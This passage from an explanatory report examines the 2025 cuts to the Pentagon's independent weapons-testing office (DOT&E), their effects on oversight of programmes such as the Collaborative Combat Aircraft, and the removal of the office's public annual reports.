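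The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects of the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some had to oversee weapons outside their expertise. The end of a support contract interrupted staff access to test data for about two months, and staff lost some of their secure rooms for classified work.

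The effects on air programmes were worse than on some others. GAO found that the air warfare group fell from 14 civilian posts to four, and had six in January 2026. The cyber group fell from ten to five but had recovered to nine. Staff also reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Evaluating the CCA would require specialists in both air warfare and electronic warfare, since its data link and radar are obvious targets for jamming.

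The office also closed two of its directorates, Defense News reported. One handled policy and emerging technologies, and probably had staff able to write the missing procedures for reinforcement learning.

DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Part of the fall is harmless, because some programmes had finished testing or ended, and DOT&E merged other entries to reflect how it was already overseeing them. But even with the shorter list, DOT&E has 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post, compared with 2.1 before the cuts.

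Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year and said that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. In a speech in November 2025, he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Soldiers go without a weapon while it is delayed, and they may be better off with an imperfect drone than with none.

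Most of the $300 million in savings would have to come from contractors and other spending, because the 96 civilian posts would cost only $24 million a year even at $250,000 each. Much of the contract work went to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that also managed the office's test data. CBS News reported that its head, Norton Schwartz, told staff the institute could not keep its existing workforce without the money.

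The claim of duplication is partly right. Each service already has an agency that runs operational tests, so a second review of its plans by other officials takes time and can cause arguments over details. But the service's agency belongs to the same organisation that wants the weapon, and the second review is meant to address that conflict of interest. To support the claim, the Pentagon would need to show which of DOT&E's tasks another independent body was already doing. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth for the analysis behind the order and the savings estimate. According to their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the department had given no justification as of May. It had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts affected testing.

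The critics' evidence has limits too. Much of GAO's warning comes from interviews with DOT&E staff, who know the work best but have an interest in keeping their jobs and colleagues. Nobody has identified a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught, but such faults can take years to appear.

DOT&E's own figures are also inconclusive. It rated the testing as adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it reported in the 2025 fiscal year, similar to the previous nine years. But that fiscal year began in October 2024, almost eight months before the cuts, so the office did much of the work before it shrank.

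The system can be made faster without cutting independent testers. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising the Pentagon's test policies, including earlier involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and more feedback from users. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. These changes should help testers find faults when they are cheaper to fix. But testers need more time for a programme if they join at the start and stay through every update, and that time is hard to provide while cutting their numbers.

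Oversight of fast-track programmes is another gap. As of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for developing and fielding weapons quickly. Its staff told GAO they were worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing, though this was not a finding that any service had done so. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

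### The reports that left public view

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, reports that DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026. These reports were the public's main independent source on how American weapons had performed in tests.

The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. It was concerned that adversaries could use artificial intelligence to exploit the data, according to 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (2026). The concern has some merit, because software can connect thousands of details from different reports much faster than a human analyst can. For example, one report might mention that an aircraft has trouble with jamming on a certain radio band, and another that a missile depends on the same band.

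But the reports were unclassified, and officials had already chosen what to leave out. An adversary has had up to 25 years to download them. On 17 August the files were still on the website, without links, and anyone with the addresses could read them. POGO then put copies on its own site. Removing old reports makes them harder for ordinary readers to find and does very little to stop a foreign intelligence service. The security argument is stronger for future reports, but officials could address it by withholding particular details.

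The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report that needs no special handling. POGO points to a second law that requires the Pentagon to make reports to Congress public, and argues that removing the reports appears to break federal law. Warren and Norcross asked for the reports to be restored and for the office to keep publishing them.

### What independent testers have published about the CCA

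DOT&E's report for the 2025 fiscal year has no entry on the CCA, and none of the 28 test strategies DOT&E approved that year is for the aircraft. This is partly because there was little flying to assess before the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2025, a month after the YFQ-42A first flew and a month before the YFQ-44A did.

The CCA's newness doesn't fully explain this, though, because the same list includes an approved test plan for the F/A-XX, a Navy fighter that had not yet entered production. DOT&E also published an entry on the MQ-25, the Navy's uncrewed tanker, which described the system and gave the date by which the Navy planned to submit its next test plan. Readers can therefore follow the MQ-25's progress towards independent testing in a way they can't for the CCA.

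Even so, the CCA may be under DOT&E's oversight. A programme can be on the oversight list before it has an approved strategy or a public entry, and the office lists some of the test plans it approved in 2025 only as "classified". By July 2026, only people with a government identity card could access the current list through the office's page, *T&E Oversight List* (2026).

If the CCA were on the list, DOT&E could approve or reject its operational test plans. Listing alone would not show how well the aircraft works. For that, DOT&E would have to publish an assessment of a particular version, including the test conditions, the number of trials and the failures. The next annual report should cover the year to September 2026, which includes the crash, the first missile launch and the production order. It would be a good place for the first independent account of the programme, if the Pentagon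 makes it public.
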